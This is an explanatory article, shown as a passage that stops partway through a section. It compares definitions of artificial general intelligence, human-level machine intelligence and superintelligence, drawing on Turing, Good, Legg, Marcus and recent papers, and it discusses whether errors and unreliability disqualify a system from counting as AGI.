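# The definition of artificial general intelligence: whether it requires human-level reliability, and how AGI differs from human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

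## Where the terms come from and what they mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about how many of those tasks it must do, how well and how reliably, so two people can agree on most of what a machine does and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Researchers who survey experts often ask about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has meant anything from doing most professions as well as a typical human to doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

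On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called Astra and said that AGI may have arrived with it or become imminent. Two weeks later, the science journalist Musser compared this claim with other researchers' views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says AGI arrived years earlier with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), because people could already ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Ben Goertzel, who helped to make the term AGI popular, had been using Astra and thought it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire Internet first. These researchers disagree only partly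 about what the software can do. They also use different criteria, with Agüera y Arcas looking at breadth, Goertzel at originality, and Bach at how much text the system needed to learn from.

### The history of the words

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that if common usage determined the meaning of "think", a Gallup poll could answer the original question, which he found absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after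 five minutes. He also expected usage to change so much by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing's paper bears directly on the dispute about errors because its sample dialogue includes a wrong answer. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the hidden player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing remarks soon afterwards that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, so the mistake makes the player look more human. A machine can therefore make human-like mistakes and still pass as a person, but a mistake that no person would make would expose it.

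The British mathematician I. J. Good set a much higher standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) used nearly the same standard for "superintelligence": an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", whether it runs on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue.

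*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on military technology and arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. By advanced AGI, Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the brain "in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that an army or a factory could use wherever it would otherwise need a human mind. The system had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious. Gubrud also expected it to be steadier than human workers, who tire, slack off and make mistakes, because a computer would reason through a problem without distraction. He wrote that merely to reproduce human intelligence would therefore be "probably to surpass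 human capability", so the distinction between AGI and superintelligence was rather unclear from the beginning.

Goertzel and the computer scientist Shane Legg revived the phrase. Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, date this to 2001 and report that the phrase meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This standard is much lower than Good's, but it was still provocative at a time when AI research had retreated from its early ambitions. Goertzel told Musser that people who even talked about building thinking machines were considered nutcases.

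Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, used the term "human-level AI" instead, and in 2005 he proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". To pass, programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides listed jobs such as receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he later softened the test to require only the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone had automated it. One of his reasons was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI adopted the employment test as its working definition and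 expected to pick a new one within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

The terms have since become less distinct. The military-journal article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms, and Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI. He separates how general a system is from how capable it is. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate.

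### Five choices in every definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count, which people set the standard, how reliable the system must be, what it may cost, how much help it may have, and whether it matters how it gets its results. If a definition leaves one of these open, readers will fill the gap in different ways. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that these are value judgments as well as decisions about measurement. They compare intelligence to health, since calling something intelligent both describes it and expresses approval, and people approve of different things.

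The history of computer chess shows why definitions of AGI include breadth. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and that Good, as late as 1976, thought a program of grandmaster strength would be "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. Chess programs passed the best human players in the 1990s, and AGI did not follow. A definition therefore has to cover more tasks, which leaves open how many and whether they include physical ones. One proposed test, which goes back to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The machine has to find the coffee maker, work out the buttons and search the cupboards. If AGI requires this, a language model without a robot body doesn't qualify, even if it can explain how to make coffee. Morris and colleagues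 require the ability to learn new tasks, but not the ability to do physical ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the exclusion puzzling, since a test of coffee-making is no harder to set up than a test of essay-writing.

The comparator is the people against whom one measures a system: typical adults, skilled workers, the best experts or a whole organisation. An app that translates a Portuguese letter easily beats a typical adult in Manchester, who reads no Portuguese, but may well lose to a professional translator, so whether it is above human level depends on the comparator. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, and they set the threshold for "competent" performance at the median of that group. This standard is harder to meet than it looks when the list of tasks is long. MIRI doubts that any single human could pass the vocational exams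 for many different jobs. If it is right, a machine that matched the average practitioner of every trade would have a wider range of skills than any one person.

People often overlook cost and autonomy when they compare machines with human workers. A self-checkout till scans groceries as well as a cashier does, but an attendant has to approve wine sales, and the till and attendant together may cost more than the cashier did. Whether the till can "do the cashier's job" depends on whether those facts count. The question of cost is older than the term AGI. Good reports that B. V. Bowden, on British television in 1962, dismissed the idea of a machine merely as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent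 one. Nilsson's amended test and the scheme of Morris and colleagues both judge a system by what it could do, so a system can still count as AGI if laws or wary employers prevent its use. Some survey designers have instead included "more cheaply" in the question, and OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems.

A pupil who memorises ten years of past exam papers can score as well as a classmate who understands the subject, if the new paper resembles the old ones. Morris and colleagues would look only at the mark, because they define AGI by capabilities and do not require human-like thought or consciousness. Bach's complaint about reading the whole Internet is about how the pupil prepared. Preparation matters even to someone with no interest in machine minds, because the memoriser will fail when the examiner rewords a question. MIRI gives the real example of self-driving cars.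 A researcher in the 1960s might have taken a car that drives itself through traffic as a sign of AGI, but Google built one using what MIRI calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance. Performance that depends on a map is weak evidence of how the car would handle unmapped roads. Someone who judges by performance alone can fairly reply that the test should be widened to include unmapped roads, as long as somebody actually runs the wider test.

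### Accuracy, reliability, calibration and jagged profiles

Most early definitions don't mention reliability. Nilsson requires only that jobs be done "acceptably", which lets whoever is paying for the work decide how reliable it must be. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did include reliability. Morris and colleagues quote his description of AGI as having "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and they agree at least that breadth is insufficient if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct. People use "reliable" to mean several different things, and a small example helps to separate them.

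Ruth and Colin are bookkeepers who each make 200 entries a month and get 190 right. Their accuracy, the share of tasks a worker gets right when trying each one once, is 95%. But Ruth puts a pencil mark beside 20 entries she is unsure of, including all ten of her errors, while Colin marks nothing. The owner can correct Ruth's books by checking the 20 marked entries, but he has to check all 200 of Colin's.

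Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. Ruth would say that she is about half sure of the entries she marked and certain of the others, which matches her results, since 10 of the 20 marked entries and all 180 of the others are correct. Colin is overconfident because he feels certain of everything and is right 95% of the time. If he said he was 95% sure of every entry, he would be perfectly calibrated, but the owner would still have to check all 200. Ruth's pencil marks are useful because she is less confident about the entries that contain her errors.

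Reliability is how consistently a person or system succeeds when tasks are repeated, made longer or changed slightly. Suppose Ruth's 20 doubtful entries are all invoices in foreign currencies, while Colin makes mistakes at random in one entry out of twenty. If his mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that he enters the same invoice correctly five times in a row is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In a year-end job of 20 linked entries, where any mistake spoils the result and nobody catches mistakes along the way, his chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Ruth will do the same job without a mistake if it contains no foreign-currency invoices. Either pattern of mistakes is consistent with 95% accuracy, so the owner needs more than that figure to decide who can work unsupervised.

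Suppose the owner replaces both of them with software. It makes the 200 entries in a few seconds and has access to the tax rules of forty countries, but it books one delivery twice because the invoice ran to a second page, which any trainee would have noticed. Software like this has a jagged profile, meaning that its abilities are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy. In 2013 MIRI described something similar, a "Kludge AI" built from the best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks and superhuman at a few. MIRI also pointed out that individual people are terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far better than average at only a few, which is a reason to doubt that an AGI must have no weak spots.

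Still, the owner has a fair idea of what a tired bookkeeper gets wrong, and he has probably arranged his checks to catch those mistakes. He doesn't know what mistakes to expect from a program that can handle the tax rules but fails at a page break. An interrogator in Turing's game would excuse a wrong digit from Colin but would become suspicious if the same delivery were recorded twice.

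## How human-level machine intelligence, AGI and superintelligence differ

Introductions to AI often list its kinds in order of ability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, lists narrow AI (a system that performs a single function at human level or better), then AGI, then artificial superintelligence (ASI), which may also set its own goals. This order holds only under some definitions, as does placing human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) next to AGI. One widely used definition of HLMI is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI, and if the definition of AGI is strict enough, superintelligence could come before AGI.

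### Machines that do people's work

Survey researchers have described HLMI by the work machines can do. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes this wording and treats it as close to AGI. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have surveyed AI researchers several times, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups use the H in HLMI to mean "high-level", not "human-level".

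Müller and Bostrom's wording exempts a minority of professions and requires only that machines do as well as people. "People" presumably means typical members of each profession, since a randomly chosen person would be a poor surgeon, but respondents have to infer this. Under Grace's wording, HLMI has not arrived if people still do even one task better or more cheaply. Software that keeps a shop's books exactly as well as a human bookkeeper, for the same money, meets Müller and Bostrom's standard for that job but fails Grace's because it is neither better nor cheaper.

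Under the cost condition, whether a machine counts as HLMI depends on the price of computing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, conservatively estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms will cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. Suppose a machine outperforms all human workers but costs sixteen times their wages. At that rate, its cost would fall to the level of their wages within two years and then below it, without the machine becoming any more intelligent.

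OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI must therefore do better than humans, but only at most of this work. Morris and colleagues, who quote the Charter, object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. The definition also leaves unclear whether "most" refers to the value of the work or the number of jobs. In a town where 20 doctors and lawyers earn more than the other 80 workers together, a machine that outperformed only the doctors and lawyers would cover most of the work by value but only a fifth of the jobs.

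### Levels of AGI and of superintelligence

Morris and colleagues use several thresholds instead of one. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each label applies to both narrow and general systems. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as Superhuman but narrow. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because it was competent at only some tasks, such as short essays and simple code. They think most earlier definitions of AGI correspond to Competent AGI, but that OpenAI's is closer to Virtuoso AGI. They call Superhuman AGI "artificial superintelligence" (ASI).

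A general system must perform at a given level on "most" cognitive tasks to be assigned that level. Morris and colleagues expect the necessary share to be very high but below 100%, because people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They don't specify the share or list the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions, finds the link between percentiles and levels under-specified. It also notes that there is no agreed procedure for revisions, so they remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has since proposed a taxonomy of abilities to test, which still uses human capabilities as the reference point.

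Shane Legg, who co-wrote the levels, distinguished the terms differently in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview with Hannah Fry. He calls a system "minimal AGI" if it "can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". His "full AGI" can do everything human cognition can do, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He places ASI far beyond full AGI, but said that every definition of ASI he had come up with had significant problems.

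To test for minimal AGI, Legg would give a system thousands of tasks on which he knows how people typically perform, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would spend a few months looking for an ordinary cognitive task it could not do, and they would be allowed to look inside the system. If they found none, Legg would accept it as AGI for practical purposes.

Legg's standard for minimal AGI is lower than Morris and colleagues' standard for Competent AGI in one way and higher in another. Legg compares a system with typical people, whereas Morris and colleagues compare it with people who have the skill. Legg's system therefore does not have to match the median translator or tax lawyer, but he allows no failures, and Morris and colleagues allow some. A system that does legal and medical work as well as the median professional but cannot count the lines that meet at a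 point in a diagram, a weakness Legg mentioned, might be Competent AGI but could not be minimal AGI.

Definitions of superintelligence differ mostly in what they compare it with. Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), is that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His 1997 version used "the best human brains" as the comparison instead of "humans". The 2014 definition leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence is like a faster human, collective superintelligence is like a group of humans, and quality superintelligence does what humans can't. A superintelligence therefore might not have better ideas than people. For example, a program that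 reasons like a good engineer but finishes a year's work in an afternoon might qualify because of its speed.

Genewein and colleagues require much more of ASI. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must take at most about a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires both a statistically significant lead over groups of experts in every family of tasks and continuing self-improvement.

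The table compares the main definitions on the five choices from the previous section. A dash means that the wording sets no condition.

| Definition | Tasks | Comparator | Reliability | Cost and help | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | A typical human | – | – | – |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers; machines must be better | – | Cheaper than workers; unaided | – |
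| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans; systems must be better | – | Highly autonomous | – |
| AGI levels, Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Adults with the skill: 50th percentile (Competent), 90th (Expert), 99th (Virtuoso) | Only as part of performance | Separate scale for autonomy | Irrelevant |
| ASI, Morris and colleagues | A wide range of cognitive tasks | Better than every human | Only as part of performance | Separate scale for autonomy | Irrelevant |
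| Minimal AGI, Legg | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | A typical person | No failures that would be surprising in a person | – | – |
| Full AGI, Legg | Everything human cognition can do | The most exceptional people | – | – | – |
| ASI, Legg | As general as AGI | Far beyond any human | – | – | – |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, by a wide margin | – | – | Open |
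| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years | Must outperform them "reliably" | A tenth of the time or less | – |

Few of these definitions mention reliability, but one can argue that their comparison with humans implies AGI must be as dependable as a person. If a typical bookkeeper never records the same delivery twice, software that sometimes does is arguably not working "as well as a typical human", even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

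### Why the terms do not form a ladder

Grace's HLMI is harder to reach than Competent AGI. HLMI requires machines to do every task instead of most, to do it better than human workers instead of matching the median, and to do it for less money. "Every task" also seems to include physical work, such as laying bricks or bathing a patient, whereas Competent AGI could be a program without a body. So a researcher could say that Competent AGI already exists and that HLMI is decades away, without contradicting herself.

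In some respects Grace's HLMI is closer to superintelligence. "Every task" is even broader than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", although the machines only have to be better than human workers, not greatly better. The main difference is that HLMI must also be cheaper than human workers. A machine that could solve problems that had defeated every mathematician, physicist and diplomat, but cost a million pounds an hour to run, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which sets no limit on cost. It would not be HLMI, because a dentist could still hire a receptionist for much less.

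Other authors use the same words for different things. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) divides AGI into Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate levels, so under its definition a superhuman system is still a kind of AGI. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI, which has the ability of the median human, with Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, but the two medians come from different groups. For reading Portuguese, Genewein and colleagues use the median of all people, most of whom can't read it at all, while Morris and colleagues use the median of those who can.

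### A measure of intelligence without a human level

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not use people as a comparator at all. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and **Υ(π)** is its score.
- **μ** is an environment, which includes both a situation and a rule for giving rewards. **Σ** adds up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate.
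- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every additional bit of complexity.

For example, an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. If an agent's reward in the more complex environment falls from 1 to 0, a gain of 1/1,024 in the simpler one makes up for the loss. Because the measure is a weighted average, an agent's strengths can offset its weaknesses.

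The formula doesn't refer to people. A typical person would have some score, but the formula treats that score like any other. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, mention the criticism that an agent's average performance across all computable worlds may be irrelevant to its usefulness in this one. They suggest that the measure could count only tasks of current or future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. It would also make the definition depend on people, since someone would have to decide which tasks interest them.

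### Whether "human level" is a fixed standard

Yampolskiy describes a company whose new AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level and that most people can't do these things either. Hardly anyone would want such a machine, so "human level" usually doesn't mean a copy of human abilities.

Yampolskiy then argues that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. But existing narrow programs can recover a password from the sound of typing, or estimate someone's age from an image of the retina, and he thinks no unaided human could learn to do this. He also borrows a thought experiment from the computer scientist Yann LeCun: if a device randomly rearranged the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve, the brain would never learn to see as well as usual, although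 the same information would reach it. Yampolskiy concludes that an AGI, which could learn anything learnable, would be equal to a superintelligence, and that human-level AI would be something less.

Yampolskiy's argument is valid if one accepts his definition of "general", but Legg uses the word differently. Legg wanted a name for AI that is as general as human intelligence, and by that standard people qualify automatically. Yampolskiy also claims that his definitions settle the debate about how quickly AI will go from AGI to superintelligence, because the two are the same. But engineers who had built a human-level AI would still have to turn it into what he calls AGI, and how long that will take can't be settled by definition.

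Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the results. He considers the claim that agent A is an AGI undefined, rather than false, unless it is made relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ giving the frequency of each task, a performance measure Π and a resource budget B.

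One of Majumdar's measures is the highest score that an agent reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks, where δ is the share of failures that the evaluator tolerates. Suppose an agent scores 1 on 95 of 100 equally common tasks and 0 on the other five. Its average is 0.95, but on Majumdar's measure it scores 1 if the evaluator tolerates 5% failures and 0 if she tolerates only 1%. Whether such an agent is "generally competent" therefore depends on δ, which people seldom mention when they talk about AGI.

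Still, researchers can specify a human standard, at least in part. Morris and colleagues do so partly by using percentiles of people who have the skill. Genewein and colleagues agree that human ability changes as better tools and education make people more capable, so they compare AGI with today's humans and require ASI to beat experts using 2010 technology.

Genewein and colleagues also reply more generally that exact thresholds are unnecessary. They argue that intelligence is continuous, and that people can discuss how AGI might lead to ASI as long as the two are far enough apart, just as people can tell noon from midnight without agreeing on the minute when night begins. Legg similarly expects that AI will eventually become so capable in so many ways that people will call it AGI and argue less about the word.

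This reply works for clear cases. A pocket calculator is not AGI, and a system that could do everything better than any group of people would be. It works less well for jagged profiles. Day and night differ mainly in how light it is, but a system can be far above human level in mathematics and below it in reading diagrams. Deciding whether such a system is AGI is more like deciding which of two towns is bigger when one has more people and the other covers more land, where more precise measurements won't help until someone decides which should count.

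### How far superintelligence is beyond AGI

Suppose a system gets these invented scores on ten abilities, where 100 is the human level for each: 60, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150, 160, 180, 200 and 250. Under an average rule, which lets strengths offset weaknesses, the system is above human level because its average is 150. Under a minimum rule, which requires every ability to reach 100, it falls short of human level because one score is 60.

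Suppose every score grows by 20% a year. The weakest ability reaches 100 after 2.8 years, which makes the system AGI under the stricter definition, and by then the other nine scores are between 183 and 417. If superintelligence means scoring at least 200 in "virtually all" abilities, and nine of ten counts as virtually all, the system reaches it after 3.3 years, about six months after AGI. Under the average rule, the system became AGI 2.2 years ago, assuming the same growth in the past, so the gap is five and a half years. The machine is the same in both cases, but the gap is smaller under the stricter definition because the system doesn't count as AGI until most of its abilities are far above human level.

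It is plausible that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, as Genewein and colleagues expect, because current models already are. But the argument's small gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on requiring all ten abilities for AGI and only nine for superintelligence. If superintelligence also required 200 on all ten, the weakest ability would determine both dates. The gap would then be the time that ability takes to double, which is 3.8 years if it grows 20% a year, however strong the other nine are.

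The gap also depends on how quickly the weakness improves. If the weakest score grows by 5% a year while the others continue at 20%, it takes 10.5 years to reach 100. The system would be superintelligent in nine abilities about seven years before it counted as AGI. Legg avoids this odd result by requiring an ASI to be an AGI already, but then both would arrive on the same day. If developers instead spent a year bringing the weak ability up to 100 and made no other progress that year, the gap would be 3.3 years. All these figures assume that it makes sense to be twice as good as a person at something, which is clearer for speed than for tact.

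One argument for a large gap is that outperforming one person is very different from outperforming many people working together. If the scores measured how much work the system does in an hour, its best ability when it became AGI would match the output of about four people. By contrast, 20,000 experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. The weakest-ability argument is therefore much stronger for the ASI of Morris and colleagues, which only has to outperform each human individually. Genewein and colleagues would place a system between AGI and ASI if it only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks.

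Copying could close some of this gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more and better hardware with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued, computing power that could run one copy of an AGI would grow enough in four years to run 10,000. But they consider it an open question whether and how far groups of AI systems are more intelligent than their members, and larger groups also need more coordination. Identical copies are likely to share the same weaknesses, so if the bookkeeping software fails at a page break, having a thousand copies check the entry may not help. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, however many copies there are.

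Another reason to expect a large gap is that a test based on typical people leaves out what only exceptional people can do. Most people never invent a new theory in physics, so a system could score far above 100 on all ten abilities and still be unable to do it. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. This is only one researcher's forecast, but although his test for minimal AGI allows no failures, he still expects progress from typical human thinking to the best human thinking to take years, with superintelligence coming only after that.

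## The arguments over whether errors disqualify a system

People argued about whether mistakes count against a machine's intelligence long before the term AGI existed. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) described the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing, to the London Mathematical Society. Near the end, he considered the argument that an intelligent machine is a contradiction in terms. Logicians had shown that, for some logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. According to the argument, a machine built for this job must therefore sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician could look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision.

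Turing replied that the machine deserved "fair play", because its designers could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of sometimes giving no answer. Suppose a program looks for a proof of a formula by trying every possible proof in turn. If no proof exists, it never stops. A programmer can make it stop after a day and answer "unprovable", but it will then be wrong about any formula whose proof takes longer than a day to find. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. Turing thought that people would forgive the mathematician's blunders but not the machine's. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

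This argument excuses mistakes on problems that no method always solves. It is a weak excuse for booking the same delivery twice, or for getting a sum wrong, since there is a method of addition that always works.

Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, reads the passage as a complaint about a double standard, in which people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same performance. He points out that a standard can be unfair to a machine that doesn't think, so Turing's plea doesn't show that any machine is intelligent. Estrada also accepts that people may have good reasons for a double standard, such as wanting driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. But a car that fails the higher standard could still drive as well as a person.

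In his 1950 paper, Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an "error of functioning", a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine do something its designers did not intend. An "error of conclusion" is possible only if the machine's output means something, as when it types a false equation. A machine that generalises from past cases will sometimes make errors of conclusion even if every part works perfectly. A language model that cites a nonexistent court case makes this kind of error, which engineers call a hallucination. Turing expected learned skills in particular not to produce completely certain results, because otherwise the machine could never unlearn them.

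### Marcus's case for reliability

Marcus's 2022 definition of AGI, which includes "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", built on an idea from *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). There he contrasted robust intelligence, which people can count on to apply what it knows to a wide range of problems, with "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. Someone who passes a driving test has driven on only a few streets during the test, but the examiner can reasonably assume that she will manage on others. If her ability were pointillistic, passing would be little evidence that she could drive on other streets.

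In 2023 Marcus and Legg disagreed publicly about the definition. Legg had written on X that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and that it was not too far off. He added that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass. Marcus replied that Legg had moved the goalposts, and compared the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He said he had given Legg his own definition eighteen months earlier, without controversy. He also said the field had found the criteria reasonable when he offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI, although two of the five tasks were beyond ordinary untrained people.

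It is hard to say who changed the standard for AGI. Legg's 2023 wording is close to what the phrase meant in 2001, according to Morris and colleagues. Marcus's definition requires reliability comparable to human intelligence but doesn't specify which humans, so Legg could have accepted it in 2022 with typical people in mind. Marcus also understated Legg's standard when he described it as beating "most (untrained) humans most of the time". Legg had written "virtually all" tasks, and some tasks are so easy that a typical person almost never fails. An adult who counts the chairs in a small room gets the right number nearly every time, so software that is right nine times out of ten is less reliable than a typical adult. Legg's definition therefore requires high reliability on easy tasks, and he made this explicit in his 2025 test.

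They do disagree about tasks that people are bad at. Marcus's example is arithmetic with long numbers. Nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, or even the best person, because a calculator should be right every time. He thinks any AGI worthy of the name would get such sums right too. More generally, he wants AGI to do what people ask of it, to decline what it can't do, and to "have the wisdom to know the difference".

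The calculator argument is a good account of what people want from a tool, but its standard is higher than the one in Marcus's own definition. A system that multiplied seven-digit numbers in its head as badly as people do would have reliability comparable to theirs, and the words "or beyond" allow an AGI to do better without requiring it. The higher standard may also be easy to meet, since a system that can use a calculator will get these calculations right, just as an accountant does by using one. Marcus's demand that a system should know what it can't do is more important, because people also expect this of each other. Clients, for example, expect a good accountant to tell them when they need a lawyer.

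### The case against requiring it

Marcus's opponents reply that people make mistakes too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig admit that the models of that year invented citations and court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But they argue that fixing every flaw, including the ones people have, would mean building a superintelligence. They compare these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Later machines are far more reliable, but ENIAC still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do many different things.

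An AGI can have flaws, but a critic could ask developers to fix only the flaws that people don't have, which might not require a superintelligence. The comparison with ENIAC also leaves out how well a system performs its tasks. A program that attempted every task and failed at all of them would be perfectly general, but nobody would call it AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that the models perform "competently" at almost any information task, and competence requires at least some reliability.

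*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, gives a fuller version of the argument and answers yes. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they look for increasingly demanding evidence, much as one might when judging a person. The lowest level is passing as human in conversation. The next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels. The lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, says that people who expect AGI to be perfect are confusing it with superintelligence. The group also thinks industry's demand for perfect reliability has more to do with profit than with intelligence.

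On hallucination, their argument can be set out like this:

1. Ordinary people have general intelligence.
2. Ordinary people have false memories, biases and illusions, and often state the resulting falsehoods with confidence.
3. So someone can make errors of this sort and still have general intelligence.
4. A fair test asks no more of a machine than of a person.
5. The hallucinations of language models are errors of the same sort.
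6. So hallucinations do not disqualify language models from having general intelligence.

The conclusion removes an objection but doesn't show that the models are intelligent, which is why Chen and colleagues also need the olympiad medals as evidence. The argument also doesn't establish how many errors are too many. Nobody doubts a friend's intelligence because she misremembers a holiday now and then, but her family would take her to a doctor if half of what she said about last week were false. Most of the published replies concern premises 4 and 5.

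### Whether machines make the same sort of errors

The philosopher Elisa Freschi rejects premise 5 in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, arguing that "hallucination" has two meanings. A language model hallucinates when it picks the wrong statistical association, she says, so its mistakes can be completely unlike a person's. Turing made a similar point in 1950 when he wrote that a machine in his imitation game would get some sums wrong on purpose, and that he expected a mechanical fault to show up as the wrong kind of mistake.

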